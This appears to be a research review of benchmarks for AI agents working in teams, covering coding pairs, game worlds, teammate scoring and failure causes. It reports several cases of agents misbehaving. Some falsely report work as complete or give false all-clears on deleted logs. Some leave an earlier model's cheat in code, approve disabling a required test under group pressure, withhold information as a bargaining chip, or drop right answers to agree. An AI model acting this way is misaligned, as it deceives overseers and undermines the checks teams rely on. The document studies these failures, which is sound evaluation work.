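Khatua and colleagues also tested the pairs without messages. With ordinary merging alone, GPT-5 pairs completed 13.9% of the tasks without messages and 20.4% with them. Once the software had tried its other ways of merging, the rate was 27.9% in both conditions. For Claude pairs, messages raised the rate under ordinary merging from 12.3% to 16.7%, but after the other ways of merging had been tried, the rate was slightly lower with messages (25.9%) than without (27.3%).

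The scoring partly explains this. Agents used messages to avoid editing the same lines, but the software later repaired many of the conflicts caused by pairs that didn't exchange messages. Messages would have helped more in a project without such repairs. Evaluators should therefore report the results of ordinary merging as well as the final score.

Agents can also agree on where to edit without agreeing on what the code should do. Suppose one agent changes a function so that it returns prices in cents, and the other adds a checkout page that treats them as dollars. They edit different lines, so their changes merge without conflict, but the page charges every customer a hundred times too much. In one failed task, the agents carefully divided up the lines but never discussed the values their code needed to share.

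Agents that shared a plan in their first message had merge conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for agents that didn't. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. The prompt encouraged this by telling agents to prevent merge conflicts and agree on exact line ranges. It didn't tell them to agree on what their functions would accept or return, so the experiment didn't test how well they would have done with that instruction.

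*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) isolates this second kind of failure by testing the same changes separately and together. On 12 Django helper functions, which the researchers set up to create the problem, 97% of the changes interfered with each other. An ideal message about the other agent's change, not written by an agent, recovered 82% of the failures, so messages can help if they contain the right facts. Such problems were rare in pairs of real code changes that had passed review, so the 97% doesn't measure how common they are in practice.

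### Poor messages, broken commitments and wrong expectations

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed tasks. They attributed 26% of the failures to poor communication. In one, an agent asked which approach its partner preferred and never received an answer. Other agents repeated status updates that contained nothing their partner could use.

In another 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that the work was complete, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner could not have found out because it had no access to the first agent's workspace.

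The remaining 42% involved wrong expectations, where one agent explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In an example from Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), one agent warned its partner that adding a section heading together with the first agent's code would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the whole section, including that code. It could repeat the information it needed but did not act on it, much like the models that predicted their partner's move in rock, paper, scissors and then chose the wrong response.

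The difference between 42% and 32% is only five of the 50 records, so the order of the causes is uncertain. The causes also overlap, since an agent that seems to have the wrong expectation may have received a message too vague to correct it.

### Human pairs and newer models

In the first version of *CooperBench*, Khatua and colleagues contrasted these results with human teams, which they said usually become more productive when they add members. Neither that version nor the workshop version tested this claim. For the version presented in October 2026, they tested pairs of human developers under the same constraints. The human pairs solved nine out of ten tasks, and the agents solved three out of ten. If the comparison covered only ten tasks, the human success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%, but the difference would still be hard to attribute to chance.

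This shows that people can handle the separate workspaces, so the division of work alone does not explain the agents' failures. It doesn't show that two people do better than one, which was the original claim. The new version also reports results on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. Pairs of the best models still failed about half the time, which is stronger evidence of a coordination problem than the overall drop. The revised list of failures combines broken commitments with wrong expectations and adds trouble using version-control tools, which track and merge changes.

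Results with newer models depend heavily on how the agents share code. In May 2026, CooperBench Reports (2026), a site with follow-up experiments, published a run with GPT-5.5 in which two agents could exchange code through a shared version-control system. A single agent completed 56% of the tasks and the pair 51%, a gap of 5 points, compared with about 20 in the GPT-5 test. But the model, the agent software and the sharing of code had all changed since that test, and any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. In 72% of the pair's failures, the merged program was so broken that no tests could run.

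A third arrangement, in which a lead agent merged its partner's work into its own and retested it, reached 61%. That is higher than a single agent's score, but the lead kept working for a median of two minutes after its partner had finished, about as long as the partner had worked in total. A solo agent with the same extra time would be a fairer baseline.

*Relic* (2026) compares solo and paired work with Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than the Claude model in the original test. An ordinary pair still succeeded half as often as one agent, completing 13 of 47 tasks compared with 26. The Relic system, which also uses two equal agents, completed 28. It seems to have removed the loss, but a lead of two tasks is too small to show that two agents were better than one. The researchers also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks from their main comparison because they considered them broken, which suggests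 that the original success rates are too low for both solo agents and pairs.

Agents may avoid much of the problem by taking turns. In CooperBench Reports' *CooperAgents* (2026), the second GPT-5.5 agent started from the first one's finished code. Across 28 tasks, agents working this way never broke a feature that a solo agent could build, whereas agents that worked in parallel and then merged their code did so seven times. On the 14 tasks with the most overlapping features, however, agents taking turns solved five, the same number as a solo agent. These tests are small, with a single run each, but they suggest that the losses in CooperBench come mainly from parallel work and merging. They also show that avoiding those losses is not enough to make a team better than one agent.

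### Long tasks and the amount of talk

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests larger teams on longer tasks than CooperBench, where pairs of agents need to coordinate on two small features. Its 100 tasks take place in an online role-playing game, with teams of 3 to 20 agents. The agents have different skills, start in different places and can coordinate only by chat. In one task, a lumberjack collects logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and a wizard combines five sticks with a bead to make a magic staff. Each log yields four sticks, so a lumberjack that stops after delivering one log leaves the wizard one stick short. Agents take one action per round, for 25 to 55 rounds, and a program checks whether the team has reached its goal.

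| Model | Tasks completed | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 26.6 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 38.0% | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 44.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B (provisional) | 34.7% | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 7.5 |

Across these six models, the number of messages has almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). Six models are too few to rule out a relationship, and they also differ in general ability. Failing teams also tend to play for longer, which gives them more time to chat. Talking too much could plausibly hurt, because sending a message uses up an agent's action for the round. In its failed tasks, GPT-5 Mini spent 26% of its actions on chat. DeepSeek instead started talking too late, sending its first message in round 5 on average, while the other main models started in round 1 or 2.

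Gemini completed far more tasks when the agents could talk. It completed 54.3% of a 35-task subset with chat on and 22.9% of tasks with chat off. The chat-off result probably comes from the same subset, because its percentage, like those of most other baselines, matches a count out of 35. Shu and colleagues also tried letting one agent read every message and coordinate the rest, which raised success to 60.0%. On 35 tasks, that is only two more than with ordinary chat, so the improvement may be chance.

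The solo baseline is less convincing as evidence that these tasks need a team. One agent with all the roles and items completed 28.6% of tasks, but this low score may reflect too few actions more than a lack of collaboration. If the solo agent also took one action per round, it had a third as many actions as a team of three and a twentieth as many as a team of 20.

Shu and colleagues also measured how much of the team's activity was useful. Starting from the action that completed the task, a language model works backwards and marks every earlier action that helped make it possible:

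collaboration effectiveness = actions that contributed / all actions

In one run of the staff task, 12 of 27 actions (44%) contributed. Gemini's overall average was 32%, and the researchers conclude that less than a third of its actions were useful. However, every failed task counts as zero, even if most of the work in it was sensible. In the tasks each model completed, 61% of Gemini's actions and 65% of Claude's contributed. The overall average therefore mostly reflects the success rate, and an evaluator who wants to measure wasted effort should look at completed tasks separately.

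Shu and colleagues found 61 errors in Gemini's messages. The largest group was 23 out-of-date or redundant messages, in which agents had lost track of what their teammates had done. For example, one agent asked whether the wizard had the sticks after the wizard had already made the staff. In another ten errors, agents confused who was who or asked the wrong agent for something.

### Which test fits which team

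The expert test suits a team that must give one answer and whose members differ in knowledge, for example a general model working with one that has read a company's legal files. The evaluator should include the run that names the expert. If naming the expert closes most of the gap, the developer needs a way to tell which agent to trust on each question. If it doesn't, the simplest solution may be to send the question straight to the expert. The ranking tasks let the evaluator control who knows what, while standard benchmarks show whether the problem also arises from natural differences between models.

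CooperBench is the closer match for coding agents that work on the same program at the same time. Its solo run shows whether to divide the work. The evaluator should also check that each agent can build its own feature alone, to find out whether a failure comes from coordination. The benchmark would be of little use for testing agents that take turns, because it was designed around separate work and a final merge.

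AgentWorld is better suited to jobs with many steps, where agents have different abilities and one agent's output is another's raw material. Because its tasks are set in a game, it is most useful for comparing ways of organising a team, such as allowing or forbidding chat. A developer who wants to predict success in a warehouse or an office would need to build similar tasks based on that workplace and give the solo agent as many actions as the whole team.

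## Scoring a single model as a teammate

A developer choosing a model for a team needs a score for that model, but tests of divided work only score the team. In the earlier example, the checkout page treated cents as dollars after one agent didn't announce its change and the other didn't ask what the function returned. Either agent could have prevented the error, so the failed test doesn't show which one to replace. The transcript may not show this either. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a team's failure usually has several plausible explanations, not one root cause.

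An evaluator can compare models as teammates by swapping them one at a time into an otherwise unchanged team. Any reliable difference in the team's results then comes from the swapped model, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide which agent caused a failure. But the resulting ranking may hold only for that team. In the maze tests of *The Collaboration Gap*, weaker models did substantially better when a stronger model had led the opening turns, so the same model can look like a good or poor teammate depending on its partner.

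### Copies, other models, scripts and people

A copy of the model being tested is the easiest partner to arrange, and it makes the two members equally strong. But the partner then changes with every model tested, so a strong model also gets strong help. A copy can also hide misunderstandings, because it may share the model's habits.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, show this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. They have not agreed what the light means. If Bob is equally likely to read it either way, signalling earns 0 on average, while removing the wall earns 5 every time. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the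 light on for a cat, which worked when its partner was a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog, so the two models failed when paired with each other.

Even copies of the same model don't always share a convention. When the prompt said that the partner was an identical model, GPT-5.2 as Alice removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to work out which animal it was.

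Newer models do better when they can prepare. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had models write and test programs for playing cooperative games with unknown partners. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 200 when one program played both roles and 196 when programs from separate runs played together. With a conventional method, in which a program learns only by playing with itself, the score fell from 172 to 36. Some newer models still had trouble. In another kitchen, the score for Claude Opus 5's programs fell from 209 to 120.

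Pairing a model with partners built on other models tests whether it can manage without shared habits. Here too, a model tends to look better when paired with a copy of itself. In the economic games of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), most of 16 models cooperated no more with other models than with a copy. But the partners' ability affects the score. In preliminary tests by Ramesh and colleagues, Hanabi teams of one Grok 3 mini and otherwise o4-mini scored between the all-o4-mini teams (11.3) and the all-Grok teams (14.9). Partners that write their own messages also write different ones in every run, so no two models face quite the same situation.

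A scripted partner removes most of that variation. It can also stage events that rarely happen by chance, such as a colleague asking for help to hide a failed test. But a script can respond only to the kinds of reply its author foresaw, and a model that finds another good way to help gets no credit.

The most direct way to test an agent meant to work with people is to use people. But people are slow, expensive and different from one another, so evaluators often have a language model play the person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked this substitute in a customer-service test with 451 people and 31 models playing customers. The simulated customers cooperated too readily, gave their information up front and seldom objected to mistakes, which made the service agents look more successful than they were with people. In *Lost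 in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer, and that simulated customers made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too bad on hard ones.

### How the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark works

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 240 tasks, 30 for each of eight dimensions of teamwork. They built 94 from real records, such as accident reports and clinical cases, and adapted the rest from existing benchmarks. The tested model joins a team of two to five members. One teammate follows a script, and any others run on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini or Qwen3-14B.

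Every task has three versions. In the alone version, the model has all the facts and no teammates. In the baseline version, it works in a team whose scripted member behaves well, except in tasks about taking over another model's work, where the model starts the task itself. In the test version, the scripted member causes a problem. Each model runs the alone and baseline versions once and the test version three times. Only tasks that the model solves alone count towards its score, so that a failure in the team is more likely to reflect poor teamwork than an inability to do the task.

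The table shows the problem in each dimension and the average test score, in percent. The frontier group is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The open-weight group is seven models that anyone can download.

| Dimension | Problem | Frontier | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | A teammate falsifies or hides a result | 100 | 78 |
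| Resisting unsafe pressure | A teammate pushes for a harmful shortcut | 96 | 75 |
| Sharing and seeking information | A teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't see that it matters | 88 | 30 |
| Keeping the team on track | A senior teammate gets absorbed in a minor problem near a deadline | 83 | 53 |
| Taking over | A weaker model has left behind a cheat or a false record | 81 | 45 |
| Taking initiative | A colleague needs help, or work has no owner, and nobody says so | 73 | 16 |
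| Emotional intelligence | A teammate with a key fact gets upset and withdraws | 45 | 9 |
| Handling conflict | A teammate demands its own split and threatens to leave | 16 | 25 |

The scripted teammate uses only prewritten lines. Two Claude models label each message from the tested model using a short list of labels, such as "complies", "challenges" or "hedges", and the label determines the teammate's next line. If their labels differ, GPT-5 decides. Software checks the final outcome, for example by running hidden tests.

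The two Claude judges chose the same label for 81% of messages. People labelled 40 of the messages and agreed with the judges' final label on 33 (82.5%, 95% interval 70% to 92.5%). In two of the seven disagreements, Wu and colleagues found that the judges' label had made the teammate give way and the model had then passed. Only one person labelled each message, so the study didn't measure how often two people would agree. A comparison with judges from four other developers showed no sign that the Claude judges favoured Claude models, though it could have missed a small bias.

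### One task from first message to score

In a task adapted from HiddenBench, a jet with engine trouble must land at Alpha, Bravo or Charlie, and only Alpha is safe. The tested model and its three teammates each have one private fact. The scripted teammate, a ground liaison, opens by recommending Bravo, which has fire and medical crews standing by. The liaison also has a report that part of Bravo's runway is flooded, but shares it only if someone asks about Bravo.

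Kimi K3.1 Pro replied with its private fact, that crosswinds ruled out Charlie, and agreed to Bravo. The other teammates backed Bravo too, and the liaison sent the jet there. Gemini 4 Argon also leaned towards Bravo at first, but asked the other two teammates whether they had any concerns. In the next round it asked the liaison for any private updates about Bravo or Alpha. The liaison shared the flood report, and the team changed to Alpha.

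Software compared each team's choice with the answer key. Kimi failed all three runs and Argon passed all three. The results were the same when both models ran at higher reasoning effort. Kimi had chosen Alpha when it worked alone with all the facts, so the task counts against it. A model's score for a dimension is its average over the tasks that count, and its overall score is the average of the eight dimensions. With 30 tasks in each dimension, this task can change the overall score by about 0.4 points.

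### Results for 19 models

The table shows 18 models at their default reasoning effort. The drop is the baseline score minus the test score. The last column replaces the conflict score with a measure of how good the agreements were for both sides.

| Model | Tasks solved alone | Overall score | Drop | Overall, with joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 230 | 76.6 | 20.2 | 84.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 76.5 | 21.3 | 86.2 |
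| GPT-6.1 Sol | 236 | 74.5 | 22.3 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 227 | 71.0 | 24.9 | 81.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 186 | 65.3 | 31.5 | 75.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 231 | 65.2 | 27.2 | 74.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 201 | 59.9 | 28.2 | 69.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 220 | 55.6 | 39.1 | 61.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 212 | 51.7 | 32.6 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 207 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 210 | 50.8 | 32.6 | 54.9 |
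| Kimi K3 | 212 | 45.9 | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 216 | 45.8 | 43.1 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 189 | 44.5 | 37.4 | 50.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 180 | 43.4 | 42.3 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 202 | 39.4 | 46.6 | 46.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 166 | 30.6 | 41.4 | 32.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 129 | 19.1 | 45.5 | 28.0 |

The nineteenth model, Ampersand, ran only at high effort and scored 55.1. The top scores have margins of error of about 3.5 points, so the first three models are effectively tied. High effort raised Argon to 82.2, the best result in the study, and helped four of the five other models tested with and without it. The fifth, Kimi K3.1 Pro, got worse. It wrote more but opened fewer files, so it missed problems that nobody had pointed out.

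Most of the loss comes from the teammate's problem rather than from teamwork itself. With the takeover tasks excluded, frontier models lost 3.2 points when they joined a calm team and another 25 when a teammate caused trouble. Open-weight models lost 17 and 42.

Because each model is scored on its own set of tasks, the comparison could be unfair. To check, Wu and colleagues estimated how each model would have done on the tasks it was not scored on. No score changed by more than 3.9 points, and no model moved more than two places in the ranking.

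The overall score correlates strongly (0.92) with an index of general capability, so a developer could predict much of the ranking without testing teamwork. But the exceptions can be large. Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are within a point of each other on the index but 11 points apart as teammates. The researchers leave to future work the question of whether a model with a higher score makes a real team better.

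In failed runs on sharing information, emotional intelligence and initiative, models showed signs of recognising the problem only 12% to 20% of the time. In failed runs on the other five dimensions, they did so 63% to 88% of the time but still didn't resolve it. For example, some models that took over a coding session pointed out the earlier model's cheat and then left it in the code.

The low scores for emotional intelligence may partly reflect the scripts. In one task, a ship's third mate has plotted a hurricane's path but hesitates to show it because the captain once told him off for raising the alarm. Under the script, he shows the plot only if the model offers to share the call to the captain. Giving him good reasons to call doesn't help, though a real colleague might have responded to them.

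### Giving way or getting a good deal

The conflict scores are the hardest to interpret. In these tasks, the model is told to seek the highest combined score while dividing goods with a teammate who represents another group. A run scores 1 if the model meets every criterion, including the best possible split; 0.5 if it holds firm without full success; and 0 if it gives in.

With a calm teammate, frontier models found the best split in 84% of runs. Under pressure, they fully succeeded in only 14% and accepted the teammate's weaker split in 81%. Those weaker splits still averaged 95% of the best combined score, which suggests that the scoring rule penalizes small concessions heavily.

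In one camping negotiation, the best split was worth 42 points. The other group's scripted leader offered one worth 40 and threatened to walk away, which would leave each group with 5. GPT-6 Astra had already explained how to reach 42, but it accepted the 40 and scored 0. Nemotron 3 Ultra miscalculated the value of both splits and insisted on its own, which happened to be the best one. The scripted leader accepted it, and Nemotron passed.

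Astra's decision was reasonable given what it knew. If the chance that the other group leaves is q, holding out is worth on average

42 × (1 − q) + 10 × q = 42 − 32q

This is more than 40 only if q is below 1/16, or about 6%. The script would have accepted the better split, but Astra had no information showing this. Rewarding firmness would make more sense in repeated negotiations, where a partner who learns that threats work may keep making them, but each of these tasks is a single negotiation.

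Giving half a point for firmness is harder to justify. When models gave in, 97% of runs ended in a valid agreement, compared with 61% of the runs that earned half a point. The agreements were about equally good, at 93% and 92% of the best combined score. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, runs where models gave in averaged about 90% of the best combined score, and runs where they held firm averaged about 56%. Different models produced the two groups of runs, so this doesn't prove that firmness caused the failures.

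Wu and colleagues tested an alternative rule that scores each run as the share of the maximum joint points it earned, or zero if there was no agreement. Under this rule, Claude Opus 5.5's conflict score rises from 7.8 to 90.2, while Nemotron goes from the highest score, 53.2, to the lowest, 67.4. The correlation between conflict scores and general capability changes from −0.34, which could be chance, to 0.52. In the overall ranking, Astra overtakes Argon, but no model moves more than two places. The objection therefore makes little difference to the ranking, but the conclusion that capable models handle conflict badly depends on the scoring rule.

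### Larger teams

A model that almost always refuses a single teammate may still give in to a group. In a software task, a teammate asked the model to approve switching off a required test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when 4, 8 or 16 backed the request. It approved in only 8% when one teammate asked and 15 stayed neutral, so the increase came from the added support, not the size of the team. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon never approved. In a simulated hospital emergency, GLM-5.3 allowed a forbidden fourth attempt to insert a breathing tube in 19% of runs with one requester and 42% with 16.

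Another experiment asked models to review their teammates' code and test logs, after entries had been deleted from one log. A model gave a false all-clear if it made a claim about all the logs without opening every one and did not report the deletion. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave no false all-clears in teams of one or four, but did so in 21% of runs with 8 teammates and 74% with 16. Astra and Sol opened every log.

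The amount of work seems to explain this failure better than the number of colleagues. With 4 teammates and 16 sets of code to review, the two Claude models gave false all-clears in 27 of 56 runs. With 16 teammates and 4 sets of code, they gave none in 16 runs. These experiments use only a few tasks, and they don't show how larger teams affect the other six dimensions.

### When asking for less help is right

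The benchmark's overall score comes from situations where a teammate has caused a problem, so it doesn't show whether a model also intervenes or asks for help when it has no reason to. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement in a maze shared by an agent and a person. Each controlled one figure, and the team succeeded when either figure reached the exit. On every turn, the agent either moved its own figure or gave the turn to the person, with or without suggesting a direction. The agent saw the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own figure.

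The shortest route always took five moves, but sometimes only the agent had it, sometimes only the person did, and sometimes both did. The longer route, when there was one, took seven. The table shows how often, in percent, each model solved a maze alone within ten turns and how often it gave the person the first turn.

| Model | Solved alone | Agent's route shorter | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
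|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 |
| Command A+ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 77.5 |
| Command R | 22 | 30 | 55 | 42.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol divided the work better than Command R, although it asked for help less often. Averaged over the three conditions, Sol involved the person in 27.5% of first turns and Command R in 42.5%. Sol kept the turn when the person had no advantage and usually gave it up when the person did, and its teams finished every maze. Command R asked more often when the routes were equal than when the person was closer, and its teams finished between 17.5% and 45% of the mazes. An evaluator who counted only requests for help would have wrongly judged Command R the better collaborator.

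This small study covers four models, the strongest of which dates from July 2026. Neither it nor the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark covers the newer GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Four of the paper's authors played the human partners, which could have affected how many mazes the teams finished but not the first turns, because the agent chose before the person acted. The prompt also called the partner a "teammate" without saying it was human, so the first turns show how a model divides work with any partner in a better position. To test whether an agent uses what a person knows, the maze would need something that only the person can see.

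## Finding out why a team failed to gain

When a team does no better than one agent, its developer can seldom tell from the transcript what to repair. It is more reliable to change one part of the set-up at a time and see whether the team then outperforms the single agent.

### Six explanations and how to test them

| Explanation | Extra run | Result that supports it | Result that counts against it |
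|---|---|---|---|
| The agents can't do the task | One agent works alone with all the facts | It usually fails too | It usually succeeds |
| They lose track of the conversation | One agent gets all the facts, spread over as many messages as the dialogue had | Its score falls about as far as the team's | It does as well as with all the facts in one message |
| They give way to be agreeable | The reflection control | Agents drop right answers in the dialogue but keep them alone | They rarely drop right answers, or drop as many alone |
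| They understand the task but don't help | Software answers every request for information; in a separate run, it makes every request | Scripted answers restore the score and scripted requests don't | Scripted answers change little |
| They make the same errors | Compare the agents' private first answers | On nearly every problem, all are right or all are wrong | Often only one is right |
| One agent's reasoning already does what the dialogue would add | Repeat the solo and team runs with reasoning turned down | The team gains only when reasoning is turned down | The difference between team and solo agent stays the same |

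The solo run and the comparison of first answers are the easiest place to start because they need no conversation. Shared errors and internal reasoning can explain why a team only equals its best member, but not why it does much worse than one agent with the same facts. Several causes can operate at once, so an evaluator should record how many points each run recovers. A team can also fail for reasons not listed here, such as averaging its expert's advice with everyone else's or skipping one of the four conversational stages that Sun and colleagues identified.

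### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes agents that can't do their part from agents that don't help. Ten copies of one model work in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory shows which agents hold each piece. Asking and sending are free and unlimited, and the sender keeps its copy. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits and nothing for helping others, but the prompt tells every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A simple script completes 204 tasks by requesting everything it needs, answering every request and submitting each task as soon as it is ready.

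Yadav and colleagues then had software either make all the requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit finished tasks, or answer all the requests, so the agents only had to ask and submit. In two further runs without this help, the researchers either added explicit rules to the prompt (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) or paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the 204 that the script completed.

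| Model | Ordinary run | Software asks | Software answers | Explicit rules | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
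| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

o3 and GPT-5 mini almost matched the script when software did the answering, so they could request the right information and use it. Both stayed below 20% when software did the asking, so most of their loss came from answering others. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly at both.

When software made the requests in this game, o3 answered 62% of them. An agent with that chance of getting each piece would get all four at the first attempt only about 14% of the time (0.617⁴).

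This evidence is causal, because the researchers changed only who did the asking or the answering. It shows where the loss occurs but doesn't establish a motive. For o3, there are good reasons to call the behavior withholding. Each agent wrote private notes before acting, and a keyword search found talk of withholding, bargaining or putting its own tasks first in 39% of o3's notes. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. The notes are only correlational evidence, but the bonus nearly tripled o3's output. It raised output more than the explicit rules did, even though those rules also required agents to send what others asked for.

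GPT-5 mini gained more from the rules than from the bonus. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that rules help models with poor competence and incentives help models that fail to cooperate, because Yadav and colleagues had put GPT-5 mini in the second group.

The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, although better requests should have helped. Its agents answered a smaller share of requests than in the ordinary run (77% against 95%) and submitted a smaller share of the tasks for which they had every piece (61% against 95%). Only 0.1% of their notes mentioned withholding. The automatic requests may have overloaded them. A run with the same number of messages, none needing a reply, could test this. In the same condition, o3 left more than half of its completable tasks unsubmitted, so withholding can't have been o3's only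 problem.

General ability barely correlated with output in the ordinary run (0.16). But eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship, and all of them date from 2025.

### Losing track of the conversation

Even an agent with a perfectly helpful partner can do badly because the facts arrive one at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions that models could follow in one message into pieces, which a simulated user revealed turn by turn. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60, so he needs five hours. The split version mentions the melting last, so a model that answers before then might say three hours and stick to it.

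Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score fell from 90% to 65%. (This is a relative drop of 28%, but the abstract reports an average drop of 39%, so the researchers may have averaged the losses differently.) The models' best runs on an instruction got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew a lot. Running each dialogue only once can therefore mislead an evaluator. Laban and colleagues observed that models made assumptions about missing details, proposed complete solutions too early, and relied on those solutions afterwards.

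Newer models still have the problem. According to *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, The Decoder's news report on a follow-up by Laban's team, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The follow-up compared performance with that on the same pieces joined into one message, so the rewording can't be the cause. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) also used matched single-message controls and found that frontier models did worse when a user clarified or revised a request over several turns.

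Without such controls, a decline is hard to interpret. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up, while GPT-5.4-mini started at 57.6% and lost only 2.1 points. But the follow-ups were different requests from the opening ones, and the model that graded them did not have access to the evidence agents had gathered earlier, so some of the decline may come from the grading.

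The matched comparisons are causal evidence that spreading information over turns lowers scores, but the reason is less certain. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model infers, not to a loss of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to reproduce in conversation the answers they gave to complete prompts. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, so they already had the necessary ability. In all this work, the model's partner is a user who supplies facts. Two agents that also argue may lose track more or less often, so the table's run in which one agent receives the facts over several turns is worth doing for each team.

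### Giving way to be agreeable

Sycophancy is excessive agreement, usually with a user. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked for it between agents in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. On everyday-knowledge questions where the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right, pairs failed to agree on the right answer in 80% to 86% of debates, including those where they still disagreed after five rounds. The pair that combined the two models scored 81.0%, compared with 85.5% for Qwen alone.

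Agents that abandoned right answers more often also had higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures rise when an agent switches answers. GPT-5-mini assigned the sycophancy scores, following instructions to look for agents that changed their answers to match others without independent reasoning. A reflection control would have shown how many of the switches the other agents influenced.

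Yao and colleagues also ran a causal test, trying every combination of eight prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker" that holds its ground to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony. Two Qwen agents did worst when both were peacemakers, but their scores ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%. The mixed pair did best, at 82.1%, when both were troublemakers. That was the best of 81 settings, so luck probably helped. Even so, it was only about one point above the pair's score without such prompts and more than three points below Qwen alone. Either agreeableness explains little of this pair's loss, or a prompt can't remove it.

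The link to post-training is still mostly a hypothesis. Yao and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes models' flattery of users to training that rewards agreement, but they did not vary the training themselves. A direct test would run the same debates with one model before and after that training, and check that its ability to solve the problems alone had not changed.

### Making the same mistakes

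Discussion is unlikely to correct a mistake that the agents share, and copies of one model often share mistakes. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that such copies cannot give each other outside evidence, because they have all learned the same things. Using different models may not solve this, since Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that different models often make the same mistakes.

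One study compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for whether the same company had made the models.

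These results are correlational, because the researchers compared existing models and didn't vary how they were built. We would also expect some agreement when one wrong option is more tempting than the rest. Mistakes in the answer key would add to it, since two accurate models would then agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong.

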